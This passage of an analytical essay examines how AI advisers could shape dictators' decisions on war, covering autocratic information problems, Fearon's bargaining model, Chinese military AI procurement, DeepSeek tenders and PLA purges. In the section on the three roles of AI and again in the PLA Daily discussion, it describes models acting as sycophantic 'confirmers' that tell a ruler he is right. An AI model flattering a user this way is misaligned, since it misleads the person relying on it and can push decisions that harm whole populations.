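# Dictators and AI advisers: military planning, ideological validation and the risk of war

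## How a dictator decides on war and where AI enters

A ruler considering starting a war depends on other people. Officers tell him what shape the army is in, intelligence services estimate what the enemy will do, staffs write plans and soldiers carry them out. Artificial intelligence (AI) can take over parts of this work. Some parts suit large language models ("models" for short), which learn from text, answer questions and draft documents. Others suit decision-support systems, a wider class of software that sorts information, makes forecasts or proposes options while a person formally decides. Political scientists have long asked whether a dictator's human advisers tell him the truth and whether anyone can stop him when he is wrong, and both questions also apply when some of the advice comes from AI.

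### Who decides

Dictatorships differ in how many people have to agree before the regime acts. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) catalogued 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, building on categories Geddes had proposed in 1999. In a party regime, a dominant party holds power. In a military regime, the armed forces rule as an institution, often through a committee of commanders called a junta. In a personalist dictatorship, one person controls appointments, the security forces and policy. The main difference is whether the people around the leader can constrain him. The constitution is a poor guide to this because, as Geddes and colleagues point out, a military regime and a personalist one may have the same formal institutions. Their examples of rulers with wide personal discretion are Qaddafi in Libya and Saleh in Yemen.

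The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. China has a ruling party with a long institutional history, yet Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, describe a government that has removed the limits on its paramount leader's power. Non-personalist regimes also start disastrous wars, as Argentina's military junta did under General Leopoldo Galtieri when it sent forces to seize the Falkland Islands. Whether one-person rule makes a state more aggressive is an empirical question. One-person rule deserves separate attention at the start because, when one man's belief decides whether to go to war, whatever shapes that belief matters more than it would in a committee.

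### The information problem

Subordinates who expect punishment for bad news stop delivering it, so a dictator has difficulty learning the truth. In the best-known version of this problem, *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) argues that a dictator, despite his enormous power over people, cannot tell whether they worship him sincerely or because he commands it. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities began sending him every prize they had for it, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

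In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled below a balcony in Bucharest. The crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, take his visible shock at the jeering as a sign that he had no idea how unpopular he was.

Gehlbach and colleagues turned the dilemma into a game between a ruler and an opposition. Their game concerns the ruler's popularity, but its central piece of arithmetic carries over to military reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler sees a 40 percent chance that his army is ready for war. A ready army always reports that it is ready. An unready army sends the same report with probability q, and q rises with the officers' fear. After a good report, the chance that the army really is ready becomes

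0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q)

The good report raises the ruler's estimate from 40 to 77 percent if q is 0.2, but only to 43 percent if q is 0.9.

People's fear of a ruler keeps him ignorant, but it doesn't by itself make him overconfident, because a ruler who knew how ignorant he was would discount the good news. To become overconfident, he must also forget to discount it or gamble that the reports are honest, which is how Gehlbach and colleagues read Ceaușescu's mistake. They also doubt that repression always leaves a ruler less secure, because the security forces that frighten people into feigning support can also prevent a revolt.

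The same thing happens between levels of officials within the state. Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, studied Chinese provinces, where leaders' careers depend partly on economic growth and leaders have some control over the officials who produce the growth figures. He compared GDP growth with growth in electricity production and use, which tracks output closely but attracts little attention. The gap between the two widened in years when a province changed leaders. This pattern is consistent with officials falsifying figures to help their careers, but doesn't prove that they did. Senior officials knew about the problem. According to a 2007 American diplomatic cable that Wallace quotes, Li Keqiang, later China's premier, called GDP figures "man-made" and preferred to judge Liaoning province by its electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans.

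Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, add that authoritarian leaders also have informal channels, which can substitute for formal reports. A ruler therefore need not rely on formal reports alone. None of this evidence is about armies, but a colonel reporting on his own regiment's readiness is in much the same position as a provincial governor reporting on his own province's growth rate.

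### Loyal officers and able ones

Egorov and Sonin argue that rulers face a trade-off between loyalty and competence when they appoint subordinates. An able subordinate is better at telling a real threat from an imaginary one, but he is also more likely to side with the ruler's enemies when the ruler is weak, which is when loyalty matters most. An insecure ruler may therefore deliberately choose someone loyal but mediocre, even if he knows how competent each candidate is, and so create his own information bubble.

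The evidence is mixed and comes largely from China. Egorov and Sonin report an analysis by Daniel Mattingly of 12,000 appointments in the Chinese military, which found that as the regime's worries shifted from foreign to domestic threats, promotions favoured political loyalty over combat experience. Other research in their survey finds that the Cultural Revolution removed the most competent members of the elite. But they also cite Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, who find that the Communist Party after Mao avoided the trade-off between loyalty and competence by rotating officials through posts and promoting from within. Shih, Adolph and Liu, also cited in the survey, find that nepotism still played a major role at the very top. A strong party therefore seems able to ease the trade-off, but a personalist ruler has no such party.

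Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, argue that the great disasters of autocratic rule typically combine a monumental miscalculation with institutions that give better-informed subordinates no chance of preventing the decision. In their account, the two reinforce each other. Repression reduces the threat to the ruler but raises what he stands to lose, which leads him to put still more weight on loyalty. Better information would not fix the institutional problem. An AI system might change what the ruler knows without changing whether his subordinates can stop him, or the reverse.

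### One decision in five steps

A hypothetical ruler wants to know whether his army could seize a neighbour's border province. His decision passes through five steps, and people currently carry out all of them.

1. Reports come up from below. Units state their readiness and agents describe the neighbour's defences. Software could sort satellite images, translate intercepted calls, or compare a brigade's claims with its fuel use and orders for spare parts. That last use is Li Keqiang's method applied to an army, and it would work for as long as the officers had no reason to falsify the fuel figures too.

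2. Analysts turn the reports into an estimate: how strong the neighbour is, who might come to its aid, how likely the attack is to succeed. A model could summarise thousands of documents in minutes, or produce the estimate itself.

3. A staff writes the plan, with routes, timetables, supplies and alternatives in case something fails. A decision-support system could propose options and test them in wargames, simulated conflicts in which people or models choose the moves for each side.

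4. The ruler gives the order. AI contributes least here on paper, since the decision remains formally his. In practice he may put one last question to a model before he signs, and the answer may matter more to him than the file from his general staff.

5. Officers and soldiers execute the order, or stall, or refuse. Software could pass instructions down, check who has complied, and steer some of the weapons without a crew.

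How well AI would do any of this is disputed. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that commercial AI succeeds where data are plentiful and systems have many chances to train, whereas war is rare and the enemy works to make it unpredictable. The article cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that the programmers would have to build in assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy could invalidate on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions beforehand. Models have improved enormously since the article appeared, but better models do not by themselves provide more wars to learn from. The objection applies most to the second step, where someone must estimate the probability of victory,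 and much less to translation or scheduling trucks.

The article also distinguishes substitution, in which a machine does a person's job, from complementarity, in which it creates new work for other people. For example, programmers once flew by helicopter to Navy ships to repair software. The distinction matters for the fifth step because a ruler who automates part of his army may need fewer soldiers but more technicians, and either group could refuse him.

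AI can fill three roles across the five steps. An analyst describes the situation to the ruler, a planner works out how he could do what he wants, and a confirmer tells him that he is right. The role depends on how the model is used, so one model could fill all three in an afternoon if the ruler asks about the neighbour's reserves, then for a plan, then whether the plan will work. A model needs no special design to act as a confirmer, because models tend to agree with their users more than the facts warrant, which researchers call sycophancy. Confirmation can also enter as early as the second step, if the analysts already know which answer the ruler wants and get a model to write it.

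### When attack looks worthwhile

A simple rule helps to keep these effects apart. It adapts the account of war as a costly gamble in Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Let p be the ruler's believed chance of winning, V the value of the prize, C the cost of fighting, and S what he keeps if he does not fight. If defeat brings him nothing, attack looks worthwhile when

pV − C > S

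If V is 100, S is 40, C is 15 and p is 0.50, the gamble is worth 50 − 15 = 35. That is less than 40, so the ruler does not attack. The break-even chance of winning is (40 + 15) / 100 = 0.55. These numbers are illustrative; no one has measured them for any ruler. They put him close to break-even because that is where advice can change his decision. If p rises to 0.60, the gamble is worth 45 and he attacks. With p back at 0.50, he would also attack if C fell below 10 or if S fell below 35.

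The letters stand for the ruler's own values, so his C may leave out most of what everyone else loses in the war. Fearon sets aside the case of leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thinks it is very important in practice. A personalist dictator is likely to be such a leader. If he expects to lose power and go to prison unless he acts, his S is low, and a poor gamble may look acceptable to him.

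Most important, p is the ruler's belief about the chance of winning. The ruler decides whether to start the war based on p, but how the war goes depends on the true chance. An AI analyst moves p towards or away from the truth. An AI planner can lower C or raise the true chance of victory. An AI confirmer can change only what the ruler thinks of the army, not its strength.

The rule leaves out the other side, which is the subject of Fearon's main argument. He imagines two parties dividing $100, either of whom can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than war. A good chance of winning therefore does not explain a war on its own. A ruler with strong prospects should be able to get a better deal without fighting, because the neighbour can raise S by making concessions.

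The deal fails when the two sides disagree enough about who would win. If both are certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much. With these costs, no split is acceptable to both once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.4. A ruler's false confidence is therefore dangerous largely because his neighbour does not share it and will not make concessions to match it. Fearon holds that fully rational leaders would disagree in this way only if they had different information. He contrasts this with the view of the historian Geoffrey Blainey, whose explanations for such optimism include leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men.

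There are three views of how AI would change this calculation. The first is that it would mislead the ruler by repeating the good news his subordinates feed into it and adding some of its own. The second is that it would make him more capable by giving him more accurate reports and better plans than loyal but mediocre subordinates can. The third is that the quality of its advice matters less than the fact that it would replace people who can now refuse an order. Which view is closest to the truth depends on whether models flatter their users, whether official doctrine influences their answers, and whether their advice tends towards escalation, meaning a step to a more violent or riskier level of conflict. It also depends on how aggressive one-person regimes are without AI, and on whether companies and other governments can restrain a ruler's use of the technology.

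## What authoritarian militaries are known to do with AI

Most of the public evidence on how authoritarian militaries use AI concerns China, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises for suppliers on the open internet. Militaries that advertise less may use just as much AI, so the amount of evidence about China doesn't show that it is ahead.

The evidence also varies widely in strength. A tender, in which an army describes what it wants and invites companies to bid, shows only that somebody in the army wanted the system. A contract shows that a company agreed to supply it. When researchers report that their own system works, outsiders have to rely on that report until someone else repeats the test. Evidence of use, such as a recovered weapon or a user's own account, shows that a system has been used outside the laboratory, though it may still work badly.

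### What the Chinese army asked for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers selected these from a larger collection using keyword searches and a small OpenAI model, which also translated the tenders into English. They read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals when analysing tenders on command, intelligence and targeting.

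CSET's figure of 9,000 rests on a broad definition of "AI-related" that includes data collection, robotics, virtual-reality equipment and smart manufacturing. The researchers chose not to count how many tenders asked for decision support, because some were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. The study therefore doesn't show what share of the army's AI effort goes into advising commanders.

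Some of the decision-support systems were meant to track world politics. The PLA wanted software to collect news, social media posts and business data and predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters from them. In one tender, it sought a system to tabulate events of a certain type and predict "the future direction of such events". At least one system was meant to help operational-level commanders, who run whole campaigns, plan their response to "major international and domestic events". Analysts and planning staffs do the same work when they write a ruler's estimates and plans.

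Other systems were for the battlefield. The PLA asked for software to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and for a way to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting tenders were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, with much attention to ships and submarines. A few were for measuring damage after a strike.

At least one tender is relevant to whether soldiers could quietly disobey. It was for software to provide "scoring of and early warning about personnel" based on the dangerous websites where they had registered, such as gambling and loan sites. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the personnel were the army's own. If they were, the army could use the same software to assess political reliability without much redesign.

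Many armies want decision-support systems, including the American one. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA also wants them because it distrusts its officers' judgement and hopes software will compensate. An army that promotes officers for loyalty over ability would have good reason to distrust their judgement. An inexperienced army would too, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979.

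Probasco and colleagues do not know whether the tenders produced usable systems or whether any unit adopted them. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was buying prototypes, many of which it may have expected to fail. But the collection contains no classified purchases, so it could also understate what the PLA has. The findings are difficult to check because the tenders are no longer online and CSET withholds references to individual documents because they are sensitive, though its researchers invite questions about them.

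### DeepSeek in tenders and contracts

The CSET collection ends in December 2024, shortly before the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous abroad. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's consent. An army can therefore use them without buying anything from DeepSeek, and its contracts go to other companies that build tools around them.

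Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of People's Liberation Army (PLA) procurement documents from the preceding six months that specified tools based on DeepSeek. The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny fraction of its purchases. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a private firm in Shanxi whose defence contracts are all for AI hardware and run to tens of millions of renminbi. 100 Trust's contracts show that the PLA is buying computers that can run models, but not what officers ask the models.

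Reuters received the Jamestown study before publication and also examined tenders itself. It saw a dozen from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, a rival family of models from Alibaba, according to the Reuters text in NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. The same text in The Jerusalem Post says Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. China's defence ministry and DeepSeek did not answer its questions. The two sets of tenders probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

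McFaul and Bresnick, two of the CSET researchers, give further examples in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026. In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, for a cyber training range and for "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. The August request has the most bearing on what a ruler is told, because the same system would read the incoming material and draft the outgoing report. An error in the reading could pass into the report without any officer noticing.

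McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying those models" for military purposes. But their examples are procurement requests, and they acknowledge in the same article that procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. In *Artificial Eyes*, the security company Recorded Future judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry have built intelligence tools on Chinese and foreign models, including models from Meta and OpenAI. Part of its evidence is PLA patent applications, which have a similar weakness, because an inventor can apply for a patent on a method that no unit ever uses.

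There is some evidence of actual use, though the uses are fairly mundane. Cheung and Lau cite a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters and said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. They also report that Chinese police are testing DeepSeek to analyse surveillance video and support officers on patrol, but that most of these applications are still pilots and the police mainly use it for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

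Chinese military researchers have published doubts about AI as well as praise. Cheung and Lau report complaints about small test samples, fluctuating response times and results that researchers could not reliably reproduce when the network was under stress. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes produced risky tactical outputs, including over-aggressive target assignments. At least some people in the Chinese system are therefore willing to put bad news about AI in writing, although criticising a drone model in an engineering journal is much safer than telling Xi Jinping that his army isn't ready.

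The technical claims in this literature need checking too. In Cheung and Lau's account, experts at a PLA artillery academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones and V3 more compact. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the full versions of both have 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Another Chinese paper puts DeepSeek at about one-eighth the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size.

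### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system based on DeepSeek could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take a traditional planning team 48 hours. The claim reached English-language readers through a Reuters investigation, which The Decoder summarises in *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*.

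If the figures are right, the system is 3,600 times faster than the planners and spends an average of 4.8 milliseconds on each scenario. The human figure is odd, because a team would have to finish a scenario every 17 seconds to get through 10,000 in 48 hours. If a hundred planners worked on separate scenarios without sleep, each would have about 29 minutes per scenario. Either the comparison assumes a very large staff, or the planners also had computers, or "analyse" means much less than what a staff does when it examines a plan.

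Each scenario could be a small variation on the same battle. If a planner varies four things, such as the hour of the attack, the weather, the defender's strength and the delay before an ally arrives, and gives each ten possible values, the result is 10,000 scenarios. For each one, a program has to place the units on a map, choose moves for both sides, work out who detects and hits whom, subtract the losses and supplies used, and repeat until one side wins or stops. A language model would need a great deal of hardware to write out 10,000 battles in prose within 48 seconds. It is more likely that DeepSeek sets up the problem and summarises the results while a conventional simulator does the arithmetic.

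A large number of runs is also little evidence that a simulation is accurate. If the attacker wins 6,000 of 10,000 simulated battles, the estimated chance of victory is 60 percent, with a statistical margin of about one percentage point. But that margin covers only random variation within the simulator. If the programmers assumed that the defenders would break after losing a fifth of their men, but they actually fight on after losing two-fifths, all 10,000 runs contain the same mistake. In the illustrative calculation earlier, the ruler attacked once he believed his chance of winning was above 55 percent. If he trusted a simulator's estimate of 60 percent, plus or minus one, he would attack even if the true chance were 50 percent.

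Validating such a system would take several kinds of test:

- Engineers could run it on past battles and compare its results with what happened. Detailed records exist for only some battles, and a language model has probably read how the famous ones ended, so the test would have to use obscure battles or disguise them.
- The army could compare its predictions with field exercises. Exercises are good for checking how fast a column moves or how much fuel it burns. They are much worse for checking whether frightened men will hold a position, since nobody in an exercise expects to die.
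- Referees could receive plans from the system and from human staffs without knowing which was which, and a separate team could play the enemy and try to defeat each plan.
- The army could record the system's forecasts and see whether events to which it gave a 70 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time.

Scoring predictions this way works for frequent events, such as whether a convoy arrives by noon, but not for the outcome of an invasion. It would take roughly 200 comparable attacks to distinguish a 60 percent chance of victory from an even chance at conventional levels of statistical confidence. No country has fought that many, so the objection in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that wars are too rare to learn from applies here. A planning system could therefore prove reliable at setting timetables while its estimates of who will win remained untested. A ruler could easily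 make the mistake of trusting those estimates because the timetables were good.

The Xi'an figures measure planning speed. A staff that can rework its plan in a minute when a bridge is down has an advantage over one that needs two days. The figures don't show whether the reworked plan is any good, and outsiders would need the simulator's assumptions and test results to judge that.

### The congressional report on Chinese models

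On 20 November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI, in which military use is a secondary subject. The committees mainly investigated the use of Chinese open-weight models in American companies' products, according to their announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) has an annex on the AI developer Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, and another annex that is classified.

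*China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, describes a procurement notice dated July 10 that specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, an environment in which personnel practise attacking and defending computer systems. The notice called for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a notice that a unit in Anhui province published in March 2025. The two notices may belong to one project, so they may not be independent evidence. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

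Other records that IANS describes show that the PLA sought AI for command as well as cyber training. In January 2026 it asked for servers for an "intelligent command information system", on which developers could work with DeepSeek and Qwen. In October 2024 it had already sought Zhipu's models for a military office network, where its own staff could adapt them. Another request named four Chinese model families and required them to work on an internal network with no internet connection.

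A model on a closed network has only its training and whatever information the army gives it afterwards. Isolation protects the army's secrets, but it also means that the model's information about ammunition stocks, for example, comes from the same officers who might be lying about them. The model could still detect contradictions between reports, but not a lie repeated consistently in all of them.

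The committees also reported that people associated with a bureau of the Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. In the report's foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee write that an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model able to build complete cyber exploits on its own. If that is right, the PLA can get a powerful tool by downloading the model, without any contact with the company.

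### Russia and North Korea

The evidence of battlefield use is stronger for Russia, because Ukraine recovers the weapons. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published the components of a Russian attack drone called the V2U and said it could search for and select targets by itself. The drone carried a small commercial Nvidia computer of a kind engineers use to run AI models in robots. The hardware makes the claim plausible but does not show how often the software picks the right target. Ukraine also has an interest in drawing attention to Western parts in Russian weapons.

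Recognising a truck from a drone is also a very different task from advising a president. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world, but that remark was about the technology's importance and doesn't show how he makes decisions. He invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so something other than a flattering chatbot misled him.

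The main evidence that North Korea's military uses AI is the regime's own publicity. State media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI, and later that year that he had called for faster development of the technology. Photographs of the tests showed drones striking targets but could not establish whether AI or a person with a remote control had guided them. The regime also has an obvious reason to make its weapons sound advanced.

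North Korean research comes somewhat closer to military planning. In January 2024 Hyuk Kim, writing for the specialist website 38 North, described North Korean work on a wargame simulation that used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program plays repeatedly and learns which moves earn higher scores. Such a program can discover tactics that its designers had not considered, including some that work only because of a flaw in the simulation. A general who has no other way to test the tactics may not be able to tell which ones depend on the flaw. The research shows North Korean interest in AI wargaming, but not that the general staff uses it or that Kim Jong Un sees its results.

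### Has a ruler relied on AI to decide on war?

No public evidence shows that any head of state, including Xi, Putin and Kim, has personally relied on an AI system in deciding to use force. The PLA has requested systems to support strategic decisions, and its suppliers have contracts for some of the equipment, but no public document connects these systems to a particular decision by Xi.

This absence of evidence is a good reason to reject confident statements that AI is already guiding dictators' decisions on war, but a much weaker reason to think that no dictator has ever asked a model about such a decision. A system for a whole command leaves traces because it needs servers, contracts and technicians. Private use is harder to detect, since a ruler can get a second opinion through an aide with a laptop and neither has any reason to tell anyone.

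A dictator could also depend on AI without knowing it. Probasco and colleagues studied tenders that included requests for software to write weekly and monthly reports on the information it had gathered. If an officer signs such a report and sends it to his superiors, they will read it as his own judgement.

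## The view that AI would hide bad news from a dictator

On the first of the three views, AI would not bring more bad news to a dictator who hears too little of it, although he might hope it would because a program has no career to protect. The program would learn about his country and army from what frightened people had written, and it would repeat their errors in a form that looks more objective than an official's report.

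### From fear to data to policy

Farrell, Newman and Wallace made this argument in *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022), shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Wallace is the political scientist who compared Chinese growth figures with electricity use. They wrote about machine learning in general, meaning software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions. They argued against the historian Yuval Harari and others who think AI favours tyranny because it lets a government centralise its data as well as its power.

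Any government has to find out whether its policies work. Democratic governments learn this from elections, newspapers and opponents who gain by exposing mistakes. Autocracies close most of these channels and rely on petitions, secret opinion surveys and statistical targets. Citizens who fear punishment keep their complaints to themselves, and officials adjust the numbers their promotions depend on, so the data are distorted before any software processes them.

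The software then learns from the distortion. Engineers must score a machine-learning program's guesses, and Farrell and colleagues expect the leader's ideology to influence what the engineers score and how officials read the results. Suppose the police use arrest records to train a program to identify dissidents. It will pick out people who resemble those already arrested. If the police then arrest those people, the new arrests enter the records and strengthen the pattern that the next version of the program learns.

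Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that American police forces can fall into the same loop. Americans who think an algorithm treats them unfairly can protest and seek redress, which makes the loop easier to escape. In an autocracy, the officials and the software have the same biases, and pointing out the mistake is risky. Automated censorship makes this worse by removing evidence. Farrell and colleagues cite a 2013 study which speculated that China was slow to delete some online complaints because its leaders found them informative. Software that deletes every complaint would deprive them of that information.

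Two of the essay's Chinese examples show that a new reporting system helps little when the people who operate it want to hide something. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting disease. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities did not use it. They punished the doctor who first reported the illness, and until important local political meetings were over, they kept saying there were no new cases. In the second example, Xi presented his campaign against rural poverty as a victory for big data and AI, but some officials met their targets by moving poor villagers into city apartments, where they fell back into poverty.

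Xi later acknowledged flaws in the campaign and worried about "uniform quantitative targets". The bad news did reach him eventually, so the loop does not shut it out completely. When errors are corrected late, a ruler can recover more easily from a flawed poverty programme than from a flawed invasion plan. The essay says little about war, beyond blaming misjudgements for Putin's invasion of Ukraine and warning that AI could strengthen nationalists and hawks.

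### A test on ten million posts

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and recommended a study that tested a similar idea. In that study, Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, examined how well AI learns to censor when people have already been censoring themselves. He used ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored their political sensitivity with a program from a Chinese social media company.

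The AI was less accurate where there had been more repression, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The loss of accuracy was larger in crises, when people start to say what they had been hiding and the government most needs to understand them. Farrell reports that adding more censored posts barely improved the results, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the censors could not reach, improved them significantly.

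The Twitter result matters for armies too, because it suggests that data from a different source can help where more of the same data cannot. But the outside source may also become distorted. Yang and a co-author warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda can also influence AI that companies in democracies develop.

Yang tested software that recognises sensitive posts, a very different task from assessing a tank brigade. His study shows that AI can inherit the distortions of a repressive society, but this view also requires AI to leave the ruler worse informed than he would be without it. Dictators have deceived themselves without computers, through the cycle of repression and bad decisions that Egorov and Sonin describe. Farrell and colleagues themselves attribute the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed more than 30 million people, to Beijing's blindness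 to actual conditions.

AI could make things worse in two ways. First, people may trust a calculated figure more than they would trust the official who supplied it. Farrell and colleagues quote the technologist Maciej Ceglowski, who calls machine learning "money laundering for bias". Second, software may replace people who know whose reports to doubt. A general who has worked with a colonel for twenty years may have a good idea of how much to discount his reports. A program that receives only the colonel's number can't discount it unless somebody has recorded how accurate his earlier reports were. Both seem likely enough, but neither Yang's study nor the 2022 essay measures how much a ruler trusts a computer's estimate.

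### The Chinese purges and the army newspaper

Jaehwan Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, applies the argument to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). Lim connects Xi's purges of senior officers with the PLA's investment in AI, two developments that observers usually treat separately.

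The purges have removed five of the six officers Xi appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, the body he chairs that commands the armed forces. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced that it was investigating two of them, the vice chairman Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, who ran the department that plans operations. Lim describes them as the last men at the top with substantial operational experience. The party expelled both in September, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). The one remaining officer, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

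CSIS's *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* counts more than 100 generals and lieutenant generals whom the leadership has purged or may have purged since 2022. By August 2026, newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

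Lim pointed out that Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee, and concluded that Xi finds the vacancies acceptable. The committee met in October, two months after Lim's article appeared, and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top governing body. But Zhang was still the commission's only member besides Xi, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). This fits Lim's conclusion, although Xi may be waiting for the party congress in the second half of 2027.

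Lim argues that the purges increase the PLA's need for decision-support systems by leaving it with fewer experienced commanders, but also make the data those systems use less reliable. The systems depend on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel. The officers who write these reports have watched their superiors disappear, so they have good reason to report what the leadership wants to hear. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* had already argued, without testing the claim, that filtered intelligence could lead the PLA's AI to overestimate the military's chances against Taiwan.

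To study what the army says publicly about the problem, Lim collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in its official newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*. He based his counts on the roughly 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. He searched the full text for Chinese keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides", and did not classify the articles by hand or with a trained program. The counts therefore measure how often the newspaper uses certain language, and the search could miss articles that make the same point in unexpected words.

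The number of articles mentioning AI and related terms rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. The number stating that a human commander keeps the final decision, or the responsibility for it, rose from 45 to 153. Lim stresses this 3.4-fold increase, but articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the message became only slightly more common among them. Still, the newspaper kept repeating it as enthusiasm for AI grew. The army has not publicly endorsed replacing its commanders' judgement with software.

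The counts of articles about data are more relevant to hidden bad news. About 340 articles connect AI with the quality or management of its data, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Some discuss specific failures, such as a system that directs fire at secondary targets because its training data were skewed. The phrase "fabricated data" appeared in the newspaper six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first six months of 2026. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the newspaper has also warned that AI may endorse its users' errors. But Lim tried several combinations of search terms and found no article saying that officers under political pressure might falsify the reports on which the army's AI depends. He found only articles about civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation and technical flaws.

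This silence is weak evidence about what officers believe. Nobody could argue in the commission's own newspaper that its chairman's purges encourage lying, so it would be silent whether or not officers had noticed the problem. Lim acknowledges this, and his argument doesn't depend on officers being unaware. He argues that an army can't use its newspaper to debate or correct a problem it can't name there. That is true, but officers could still discuss the problem in classified studies or in private.

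The leadership certainly knows that some reports are false. At the end of 2025 the commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Whether such rules work depends on an officer's incentives. Suppose admitting that his unit is unready costs him F, while a false report costs him G if someone detects it, which happens with probability d. Lying pays as long as

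dG < F

If inspectors catch one false report in ten, the punishment for lying has to be more than ten times as bad as the punishment for admitting the truth in order to deter lying. Where admitting failure can already end a career, there is not much room for one that severe. The leadership could do more by being gentler with officers who admit problems, or by catching more lies, perhaps through monitoring that bypasses officials.

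No public data show whether the purges have made reporting less honest. Another reading, in the China Leadership Monitor, is that most purges are meant to clean up corruption-prone parts of the army and prepare it for combat, although the loss of experienced officers has probably set that goal back. If the officers who left were the ones falsifying records, their successors' reports could be more accurate. A new commander also has a reason to be frank at first, since he can blame his predecessor for any problems he finds. But in the provinces Wallace studied, growth figures looked less reliable in years when leaders changed, which is a reason to doubt that turnover makes officials honest.

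### How 60 becomes 84

A small calculation shows why feeding the system more reports would not solve the problem. The numbers are invented. An army has 100 units, whose true readiness averages 60 on some scale. Each unit's report contains a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, because officers misjudge things in both directions. The report then passes through three levels of command, and each level adds 8 points to please the next. The average that reaches the ruler is

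60 + (3 × 8) = 84

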